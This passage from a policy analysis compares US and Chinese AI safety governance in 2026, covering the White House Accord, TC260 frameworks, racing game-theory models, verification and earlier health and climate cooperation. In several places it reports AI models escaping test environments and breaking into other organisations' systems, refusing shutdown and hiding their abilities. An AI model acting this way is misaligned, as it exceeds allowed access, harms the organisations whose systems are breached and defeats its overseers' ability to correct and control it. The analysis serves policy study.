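2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

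Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licences for new models. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't qualify because it resisted shutdown or deceived its testers, and the order never mentions loss of control. China's practical efforts also lean towards cyber risks. CAICT tested coding models for their usefulness to hackers, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of hacking risks.

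Companies in both countries may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. An American company could find it unwise to refuse the NSA, just as a Chinese company could find it unwise to ignore TC260, so a reader who is skeptical of the word in one country should also be skeptical of it in the other.

The order's history is better evidence of American priorities than its text. Trump withdrew an earlier version because of concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues' *New AI Executive Order* (2026). He signed the new version within weeks, so concerns about competitiveness only delayed the policy. Three days later,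 he signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced one that President Joe Biden had issued in October 2024, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explains to Chinese readers.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration came closest to addressing loss of control in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The title is misleading because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the Accord isn't specifically about systems that surpass people. The Chinese term *anquan* is similarly hard to interpret because it can mean either "safety" or "security".

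The six companies that signed the accord are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved.

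The clause about unintended access came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Breaking into other systems against the developer's wishes is a small, real example of the behaviour that makes people fear *shikong*. Two weeks earlier, TC260 had described models escaping from test environments, so officials in both countries were responding to the same kind of evidence at almost the same time.

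The Accord creates no legal duties, although its text says that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). According to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026), many of the executives at the White House that day had called for a slowdown after AI agents went rogue, but they promised instead to check their own work.

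On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold their board reviews by then. China has set no comparable dates for its developers, so the Accord is ahead on this point. But the companies will choose their own auditors and face no penalty for missing a deadline.

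### An institute loses the word "safety"

In 2024, under Biden, the US AI Safety Institute planned to lead "an inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Singer and colleagues treated the word order in CnAISDA's English and Chinese names as a clue to Beijing's motives. The American name change is worse by that standard, since it dropped "safety" altogether. But a name is weak evidence in both cases. The American center kept testing models after the change, which CnAISDA has never done itself. Trump's June order is stronger evidence, since it has the NSA decide which models matter most and doesn't mention the center.

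### What a 2024 comparison found

Wasil and Durgin made the most direct attempt to compare what the two countries say about extreme AI risks. They collected public statements by officials, scientists and company leaders. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (通用人工智能), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and used the results to find more search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. The two followed a similar procedure for the United States.

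The researchers found that experts in both countries worried about runaway self-improvement and AI systems that escape human control. Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, warned in 2020 of systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive". US Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. A Chinese standard issued by TC260 in early 2024 told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also told companies to suspend users who repeatedly entered "illegal, unhealthy" information. The researchers found nothing similar on the American side.

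They acknowledge that they chose statements by judgment, didn't try to be comprehensive, saw nothing that officials said in private and expected opinion to change quickly. A more serious limit is that they looked only for statements acknowledging extreme risks and left out the debate over whether those risks are real. Like the IDAIS signatures, the collection can't show how common the fear is, though it does counter Mahnken's suspicion that nobody in China is discussing the subject.

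The two lists of quotations also draw on different kinds of sources. Of the five American quotations about safety, three come from members of Congress and one from Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada. Of the seven Chinese quotations, three come from a single TC260 document and the rest from scientists. Neither list includes a national leader.

In 2024, the study reported that China had no AI safety institute, but it now has CnAISDA. Xi has also spoken publicly about loss of control. Citizen Digital's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that Trump, on his first day back in office, scrapped Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results with the government. Anyone who repeated the study today would still find plenty of worried people in both countries, but could easily miss that the White House had become less interested in regulation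 while Xi had begun to sound more concerned.

### The two governments side by side

| Test | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's words | Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" (24 September 2026, in Roytburg) | Xi calls for measures to "forestall loss of control" (Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026) |
| Most specific official text on loss of control | Companies should stop models from entering systems in unintended ways (Accord, 29 September 2026, in Mascellino) | Some models have refused shutdown and hidden their abilities (TC260's framework 3.0, September 2026) |
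| National rules on advanced models | Access before release is voluntary (White House order, 2 June 2026) | Binding rules mainly control political content (Sheehan and Singer, October 2025) |
| Deadlines | Companies hire auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, 4 December 2026) | 70% adoption of AI by 2027 (AI Plus programme, August 2025) |
| Safety institute | Tests models, but lost "safety" from its name (Commerce Department, June 2025) | No dedicated staff or budget (AI Frontiers, autumn 2025) |
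| When safety conflicts with competition | Trump withdraws the first version of his order (Cooper and colleagues, 8 June 2026) | Xi keeps encouraging open-source AI (Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026) |

China does better on its leader's statements, and the United States does better on deadlines and testing. Both governments put competition ahead of AI risk when the two conflict. The table therefore supports the reading that AI risk is a low priority for both, and anyone who cites the last row as evidence that China is insincere would have to say the same of the United States.

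The table leaves out American states, which have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. But in June 2026 members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state AI laws. China has no equivalent to these state laws, because a province couldn't defy Beijing on AI.

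### Where the comparison breaks down

Americans can argue about AI in public with few restrictions, so anyone counting public warnings will find more in the United States even if people in China are just as worried. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September 2026, and that a senior safety researcher at the company put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. An equally worried engineer at a Chinese company might say nothing. The American warnings show that some people who build advanced AI are frightened, but they don't show that the US government is, and it has mostly resisted what those people ask for.

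American companies have also acted on their fears more visibly than Chinese ones. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic that month, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had slowed down too. Both then asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. These were bigger sacrifices than Z.ai's two-week delay, but Roytburg points out that only a few rich companies could easily meet the safety requirements Amodei and Altman propose. Even if their warnings are sincere, they may also help their companies against smaller rivals.

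Elections make American policy less durable than China's. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and his memorandum on national security lasted about 20 months. Xi has called for human control of AI since October 2023 and doesn't face competitive elections. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry that the next president will abandon whatever Trump signs, but the next president could also change Trump's position, as Americans who dislike it may hope.

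Washington's decision to rely on voluntary promises is stronger evidence of reluctance to limit AI than Beijing's failure to pass a comprehensive AI law, because US limits have to hold up in court. Musk's xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. Unlike Beijing, a US president who wants a lasting limit on AI needs a law that will survive such challenges.

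### Is Washington now the less willing partner?

Trump's statements make a strong case that the US is the less willing partner. He has repeatedly rejected global rules, while Xi keeps asking for cooperation. His administration's most detailed safety document leaves enforcement to the companies. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (Kelly, 2025) argues that American policy increases the danger that somebody will build general AI without being ready to contain it.

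But it is easy for Xi to sound willing while Trump is refusing. Nobody has publicly proposed a verified limit on Chinese AI development to him, so he has never had to turn one down. He also has something to gain from sounding willing, since looser American chip controls were among his main requests at the September summit.

How the two governments compare depends on the level of partnership. Both have agreed to regular talks. The United States looks at least as willing as China to exchange incident warnings, because Bessent proposed them. Technical exchange would be harder for Washington than it was in 2024, because its main test of advanced models is now classified. Trump has come close to publicly refusing checked limits, while Xi has avoided the subject. Xi's silence doesn't show that Beijing would accept them.

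### Do Chinese words cost less?

Voters, courts, journalists or rivals can punish some leaders for breaking a public promise, but Xi faces almost none of these checks. If he promised human control of AI and then let companies release dangerous models, censors could delete the complaints. A promise from Xi should therefore count as weaker evidence of fear than the same promise from a leader who has to answer critics.

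This argument is right about Xi, but it makes the United States look better than it should. Trump dropped Biden's order with no obvious penalty, and courts can't enforce a "morally binding" accord. How companies and officials act under scrutiny is better evidence about the United States. If a company hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December, reporters will probably find out and report it.

Xi's statements also put pressure on officials in a way that Trump's don't. Once Xi has called for measures against loss of control, Chinese officials have to show that they are working on them. But they could satisfy him with another voluntary framework, because he hasn't said what the measures should achieve. Breaking a specific promise to Washington would hurt Xi more, since his censors couldn't silence an American complaint.

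## Working out whether shared fear is enough for cooperation

Two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still race to build it. Each may expect the other to go ahead regardless, and conclude that holding back would leave it behind without removing the risk of disaster. The fifth premise, that shared fear can produce an agreement both sides keep, therefore needs its own argument. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to work out when fear is enough.

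### A model with two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. A country that races alone gets ahead, which is worth V to it, and the other falls behind, which costs it V. If both race or both hold back, neither gets ahead. A catastrophe would cost each of them L. The first country to race adds q to the probability of catastrophe, and the second adds r. On average, a country can then expect these results:

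| Its choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −V − qL |
| Race | V − qL | −(q + r)L |

If the other country holds back, racing pays when V is greater than qL. If the other country races, racing pays when −(q + r)L is greater than −V − qL, which simplifies to V being greater than rL. There are three main cases:

- If V is greater than both qL and rL, each country races whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
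- If qL and rL are both greater than V, each country holds back whatever the other does.
- If rL is less than V and V is less than qL, each country holds back only if it trusts the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

In a rarer fourth case, qL is small, rL is large, and V lies between them. Each country then wants to be the only one racing and tries to scare the other out of racing.

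Now suppose that being ahead is worth 10 and a catastrophe would cost 100.

| Added risk | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = r = 0.05 | 0 each | Racer 5, other −15 | −10 each | Both race |
| q = r = 0.20 | 0 each | Racer −10, other −30 | −40 each | Both hold back |
| q = 0.20, r = 0.05 | 0 each | Racer −10, other −30 | −25 each | Depends on trust |

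With both risks at 0.05, if the other country holds back, a country does better by racing (5) than by holding back too (0). If the other country races, it also does better by racing (−10) than by holding back (−15). Both therefore race and lose 10 each, even though they know the danger and could have avoided it. With both risks at 0.20, each country does better by holding back whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other.

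When q is 0.20 and r is 0.05, the first country to race creates most of the danger. A country that expects the other to hold back should do the same, because it gets 0 by holding back and −10 by racing. If it expects the other to race, it should race too, because it gets −25 by racing and −30 by holding back. On these figures, it should hold back if it thinks the other country is more than one-third likely to do so.

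Shared fear is enough for cooperation only in the high-danger case. In the assurance game, two equally frightened governments can still fail to cooperate, and they need some evidence of each other's intentions to succeed.

The result depends on how bad a catastrophe looks compared with falling behind. If leaders thought it 100 times as bad instead of 10 times, a 5% risk from each racer would be enough to stop both. If they valued being ahead at 25 instead of 10, even a 20% risk wouldn't be enough. Trump's post that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, implies that being ahead is enormously valuable. A Chinese leader who thought that falling behind would endanger the Party could reason the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then counters that supporters may overestimate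 the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### What the model leaves out

Faster AI could also bring both countries economic growth and better medicine. Suppose each gains 15 from these benefits when both race. With both risks at 0.05, each gets 15 − 10 = 5 from the race and prefers it to mutual restraint, so they have no dilemma to solve. A government that puts growth first, as Beijing and Washington both say they do, may see the choice this way.

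The model also has only two players and treats each as a single decision-maker. In reality, companies can move faster than their governments want, and other countries could race while the United States and China hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research projects on general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete with the leading laboratories, but a pause by only two countries would give the others time to catch up.

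Each country also cares who wins the AI race. An American official who thinks Chinese developers are careless might race in order to make AI safer, and a Chinese official might think the same of American developers. By racing, both would increase the danger they were trying to reduce.

Finally, the countries in the model choose once and can't respond to each other. Real governments can watch a rival and change course, which makes restraint easier in some ways and harder in others.

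### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build AI, each choosing how many precautions to take. The team with the most skill and corner-cutting combined finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster if its precautions fail. The teams' "enmity" ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

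Suppose, in their model, that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest, and that nobody knows how skilled any team is. Two teams with maximum enmity then have a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams have an 80% chance. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. The teams dread a disaster equally in all three cases, so only the rivalry explains the difference. This is encouraging for diplomats, because reducing hostility may be easier than making a government more afraid.

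Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can increase risk. In their example of two bitter rivals, the risk rises from 50% to 67% once the teams learn how skilled they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualified this in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, which modelled competition between states and found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the same two effects: rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut corners to win. The United States and China are fairly close, so telling each other exactly how capable their best models are might increase the risk.

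*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival companies that can watch each other and speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of the safety research. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, a race can't last, because the leader gains by slowing down. At risk levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh, both economists, think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

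If each side can see the other speed up and promptly speed up in response, neither gains much by breaking a truce, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes less hopeless and more like an assurance game. But this works only if each side notices quickly. At moderate levels of risk, restraint breaks down when a company can hide its progress for too long.

Faster progress in safety research can also lower the level of risk needed for restraint. In one version of the model, suppose safety advances half as fast as a racing company can, and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's does. Restraint becomes possible when the rate of disaster reaches 0.5 in the model's units, and racing stops being stable above 1. If safety advances three-quarters as fast, these thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A rate of 0.6 would then rule out a permanent race, whereas at the slower pace either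 racing or restraint could be stable. Sharing safety research could therefore make restraint more likely as well as making AI safer, though in another version of the model racing can remain stable however fast safety improves.

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models companies that want to stop only if their rivals do. Some rivals may be of a type that never stops, and trust is a company's belief that its rival isn't one of them. When trust is low, both companies race until disaster strikes. When it is moderate, they might stop at once or never. When it is high, two companies that would each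 stop if the other did are very unlikely to race forever.

In that model, better monitoring can also make companies slower to stop. A company that can quickly see when its rival has stopped may wait for the rival to go first, and the rival may be waiting too. A treaty that sets one date for both countries to slow down would avoid this problem better than inviting one to follow the other's example.

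*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers a little experimental evidence. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain their choices, which reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. But a player's risky choices endangered only that player, and volunteers in a game are a weak guide to what Xi or Trump would do.

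### Subjects that rivals can discuss safely

Governments can cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down, but some joint research would help a rival build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four fields for four dangers. Joint work could make all AI more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden flaw in a shared system.

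| Field | Main danger | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors see secret hardware, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Easier |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | One side bends the standards to suit its companies | Easier |
| Shared computers and software | A partner uses them to build more capable AI | Harder |
| Methods for testing models | Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities also improve it | Harder |

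Testing can be dangerous because a method for measuring a model's full abilities can also increase them. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. But the danger varies within each field. Tests for biased answers reveal little, while tests of a model's ability to attack a power grid might reveal how the grid works.

The judgments come from the researchers' reasoning, not from a trial with rival governments. Several of them, including Scott Singer and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, also work on dialogue with China, so they have some interest in finding subjects to discuss. Still, they identify specific dangers that a sceptical official could check. They also note that since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, so this kind of cooperation is already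 common among academics.

Chinese experts have endorsed a similar approach. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a scientific meeting Singapore organised that May. The document identifies "areas of mutual interest" where competitors lose little by sharing, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk and certain ways to verify claims. Zhou's support is the most useful because his laboratory builds advanced models.

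Complicated safeguards are harder to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews Jeffrey Ding's work on nuclear safety, which found that sharing more complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A common form for reporting accidents is simple enough for rivals to share now, but a method for controlling the newest models might be too complex.

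### When the two governments disagree about the danger

Suppose China thinks it is in the assurance game, with q at 0.20 and r at 0.05, while the United States thinks both risks are 0.05. The United States will race whatever China does. China can predict this, so despite its sincere fear, it races too and expects to lose 25.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. It left out international declarations to see what each country told its own people. The two sides agreed strongly that AI should be reliable and that users should know how it works. The Chinese documents showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but the American documents discussed these dangers much more.

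China and the United States could also use the same word to mean different things. American documents addressed whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon, while CAICT listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content alongside gambling and pornography. A developer could satisfy CAICT's rule by blocking certain answers without finding out how much its model could help a terrorist.

The comparison is now out of date for both countries. Much of the American material came from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump cancelled, and TC260 has since described models that resist shutdown. Both countries also have new evidence from their own laboratories. Besides the American incidents, the German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026, so Chinese officials no longer have to rely on American examples.

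The two governments don't need identical estimates of the risk. With V at 10 and L at 100, a risk above 10% from each racer is enough for restraint, so a government that puts it at 12% and one that puts it at 40% would both choose restraint. Shared tests could help bring both estimates above 10%. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese laboratories knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. Better testing in China might therefore do more for cooperation than another joint declaration, provided the results are alarming. Reassuring results would rightly weaken the case for limits.

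### Checking that the other side complies

Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to cheat on a limit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that races in secret gets 5 if nobody notices, but −10 if the other country finds out in time and starts racing too. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. (The assurance game also required one-in-three trust, but that is a coincidence.) So reliable checks can produce restraint even where fear alone can't.

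The hard part of verifying an AI agreement is catching a government that is determined to hide a project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on defeating inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several overlapping checks, including inspections, suppliers' records, cameras in data centres and infrared satellite images. A large data centre would be difficult to hide from all of these checks because it needs a lot of specialised equipment.

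Inspectors would have more trouble if developers spread training across many small sites, though whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still work. A government could also gain an advantage from better ideas without using more chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research, such as automated code reviews and sting operations. Some are hard to imagine in practice, since a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to Americans would risk prison, and neither government is likely to let foreigners read its best laboratories' code.

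Beijing might also fail to comply despite sincerely intending to. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions until central inspectors arrived. Officials who see a local AI company as a source of growth could protect it in the same way.

Chinese and Western researchers have started to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. The paper shows that Chinese scholars feel able to discuss inspections openly with foreigners, but because the Safe AI Forum published it, it doesn't show what either government would accept. Nobody has yet demonstrated a system that would reliably catch a well-funded state cheating, and this is a stronger argument against verified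 limits than any doubt about Chinese sincerity.

### Suspicion of a hidden motive

Chinese and American officials each suspect the other side of using calls for safety and restraint to get ahead. In his essay calling for slower development, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to slow Chinese progress by restricting chips. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China has accused the United States of wanting a "monopoly of the AI industry", while Trump warns that regulating AI would help China.

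The suspicion is partly justified, because a freeze favours whoever is ahead. Suppose a freeze would leave China behind for good, a loss of 10, and that China could draw level by racing. When the risks q and r are both 0.05, the loss from racing is also 10, so China gains nothing from the freeze. When q is 0.20 and r is 0.05, the loss from racing is 25, and China should accept even an unfair freeze. China's leaders could therefore be moderately afraid of losing control and still refuse a freeze because of its terms, so a refusal would not prove that they have no such fear.

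Americans have the opposite worry, that Beijing will talk about safety in order to get better chips. But a sincerely frightened government would also ask for chips if it thought it could get them, so the request is weak evidence either way. Offering something that helps only with safety would be a better test. If Chinese negotiators accepted a common format for reporting accidents without asking for looser export controls, it would be less likely that they were using safety talks to get chips.

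Talks can also serve a hidden purpose. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed value dialogue for what it reveals about China, which is what a suspicious Chinese official would fear. Negotiators can limit this problem by choosing subjects that reveal little. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments were discussing warnings about AI incidents despite American accusations of AI theft. Both sides could see that such warnings would be useful without believing in each other's good intentions.

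### China's preference for the United Nations

Chinese officials often say the United Nations should lead on AI governance, while the Trump administration rejects global rules. A sceptic can conclude that Beijing wants a forum where it can win support from developing countries and has little interest in a deal that would bind its own laboratories. The UN is also a poor place to negotiate inspections of data centres, because most members have no advanced models to inspect but could still delay an agreement.

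But Beijing has not insisted on working through the UN. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that China had agreed to a dialogue with the United States alone, as well as a channel for AI incidents. China's preference for the UN is therefore an obstacle to only some agreements. The two approaches could also be combined. Two countries can settle technical details faster than 193 can, but a limit on the most advanced AI would eventually have to cover developers in other countries, and the UN could help with that.

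### How much fear and trust each level needs

The same model applies to smaller agreements if V is redefined. In an agreement on warnings, for example, V is what a government gains by keeping quiet about its accidents. Dividing V by L gives the added risk of catastrophe that would make cooperation worthwhile. The values of V below are invented, and L is 100 throughout.

| Level | Gain from refusing to cooperate (V) | Added risk that outweighs it | Trust needed |
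|---|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | 0 or less | None | Almost none |
| Incident warnings | 0.5 | 0.5% | That the other side won't exploit a warning or send false ones |
| Technical exchange | 2 | 2% | That shared methods won't mainly help the other side to build better AI |
| Checked limits | 10 | 10% | That inspectors would catch cheating in time |

Regular talks can be worth holding for the information alone, even without shared fear. For warnings to be worthwhile, a government only has to think that silence would raise the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely for years could still accept that, particularly if warnings also helped against hackers. Technical exchange requires more fear and a careful choice of subject, so shared protocols are a better place to start than joint tests of the newest models.

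On these figures, cooperation on limits requires 20 times as much added risk as cooperation on warnings. CAICT's medium-low ranking of loss of control and Trump's opposition to new limits suggest that leaders either put the danger well below that level or value winning too highly for it to matter. The two countries are therefore probably in the prisoner's dilemma over limits today. More frightening evidence or inspections good enough to make cheating not worth the risk could move them out of it.

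Trust can also grow from one level to the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with secure lines between officials and voluntary commitments, then turning them into a formal agreement later. This order makes sense because a government that has received several honest warnings about accidents has some evidence that its rival keeps promises. It would still need inspectors before agreeing to limits, since a rival that is honest about accidents might cheat when it could gain 20 times as much.

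## Comparing earlier US–China cooperation on shared threats

The payoff model shows when two frightened governments should cooperate, but Beijing and Washington may not behave as it predicts. How they have handled other dangers is better evidence, as long as the examples aren't picked to suit a conclusion. A supporter of cooperation could cite only Ebola, for instance, or a sceptic only unanswered phone calls. Each case below is therefore a threat that both governments called shared and on which they set up joint work. Infectious disease, climate change, fentanyl, nuclear terrorism and military accidents all qualify. So do a few others, such as terrorism after September 2001, but these five include clear failures as well as successes.

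The rule leaves out threats on which the two countries never began cooperating, so it makes them look more cooperative than they are. This bias matters less for AI because they have already agreed to talks and an incident channel.

### Disease before 2018

American and Chinese scientists worked together on influenza long before SARS. Under a 1989 agreement, Americans helped China collect flu samples, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) analysed them in Atlanta. Seligsohn, in *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, also describes an early failure. After a deadly bird flu appeared in Hong Kong in 1997, the World Health Organization (WHO) sent a team to southern China to look for its source. Officials closed the live-bird markets before the visit, refused to show the team a typical farm and played a video of a high-tech one instead.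 Someone described the trip to Seligsohn as a "complete whitewash". Foreign inspectors at an AI laboratory could be misled in similar ways.

SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and local officials hid it from Beijing. It infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. *China's Health System Reform and Global Health Strategy* (Bouey, 2020) reports that the Chinese government punished over 1,000 officials and spent $850 million rebuilding its disease control centre on the American model. The United States and China agreed in 2004 to expand flu surveillance, and within ten years China's network had 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals.

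China wanted its flu centre to become one of the WHO's few top-level collaborating centres, and Seligsohn thinks this goal helped Chinese health officials win support at home. The WHO had clear standards, so even a government that mainly wanted prestige had to build real laboratories. Even if the instrumental reading of China's AI policy is right, Beijing's wish for status could similarly produce useful safety work, provided foreign institutes recognised CnAISDA as an equal only once it tested models.

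In 2014 the two countries worked together against Ebola in West Africa. Gayle Smith, who helped run the White House response, recounts in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy* that she showed China's ambassador a graph of how fast the disease could spread. In November he brought her a photograph of American troops unloading mobile laboratories from Chinese planes. Experts from both countries then worked side by side in Sierra Leone. Smith's role gives her an obvious reason to view the cooperation favorably, but she also reports that China gave far less than the United States and that the two countries' troops didn't coordinate on the ground. She suggests that Beijing helped because it understood epidemics after SARS, had workers and investments in the region, and wanted recognition as a responsible power.

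### When the outbreak was in China

COVID-19 was a much harder test, because the outbreak began inside one of the two countries. Dali Yang (2026) points out in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* that it struck after China had spent years building up its surveillance. Doctors were supposed to report any pneumonia of unknown cause to a national system created for such cases. But when Wuhan officials announced 27 cases on 31 December 2019, there had already been 104, including 15 deaths. Bouey cites reports that the head of China's disease control centre heard about the outbreak from private group chats. Local leaders kept the official count low during their annual political meetings, and two teams of experts from Beijing wrongly concluded that the disease didn't spread between people.

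The United States had also weakened the partnership. According to *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020), the CDC's staff in China fell from 47 to 14 during 2019. The number of Americans there working on new diseases had fallen from four to none since 2017. Nobody knows whether those four would have learned of the outbreak sooner if they had still been there.

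The heads of the Chinese and American disease control centres spoke by phone on 3 January 2020, and three days later the American offered help. China published the coronavirus's genome on 11 January. But by late February, when Haenle and Tcheyan wrote *Can the United States and China Cooperate on the Coronavirus?* (2020), it had still not answered an American offer to send a team. They thought Beijing might not want to look incapable or lose control of information, or might distrust Washington. They thought the two governments might still cooperate on epidemics in other countries, but were less confident about an epidemic in China or the United States.

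A serious loss of control over AI would probably begin in the United States or China, since they build the most advanced models. The government concerned would be embarrassed, short of information and worried about exposing secrets. COVID-19 is therefore a better guide than Ebola to what would happen.

The years of cooperation still did some good. Bouey puts the delay in Wuhan at three weeks, compared with four months for SARS, and Seligsohn attributes part of the improvement to earlier American and WHO help. But COVID-19 also spread faster than SARS, and an AI agent that escaped onto the internet could spread even faster.

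Some professional contacts have survived. The CDC still helps train Chinese epidemiologists, and *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* describes a "reservoir of mutual respect" between the two countries' health workers. But the United States has left the WHO, as the Center for Global Development's *Escaping the Kindleberger Trap* notes, so the two governments have lost the go-between that Seligsohn considers most useful in a crisis.

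### Climate: two ways to leave

In November 2014, Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* states that the two countries produced over a third of the world's emissions. Their deal gave momentum to the 2015 Paris Agreement, according to The Diplomat (2025). But each country chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it, so the deal resembles Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" more than a verified limit on AI.

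Beijing interrupted this work on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures, cancelling three sets of military meetings and suspending climate talks, anti-drug work and cooperation on crime and migration. The Diplomat (2022) observed that these were top priorities for the Biden administration, which is presumably why Beijing chose them.

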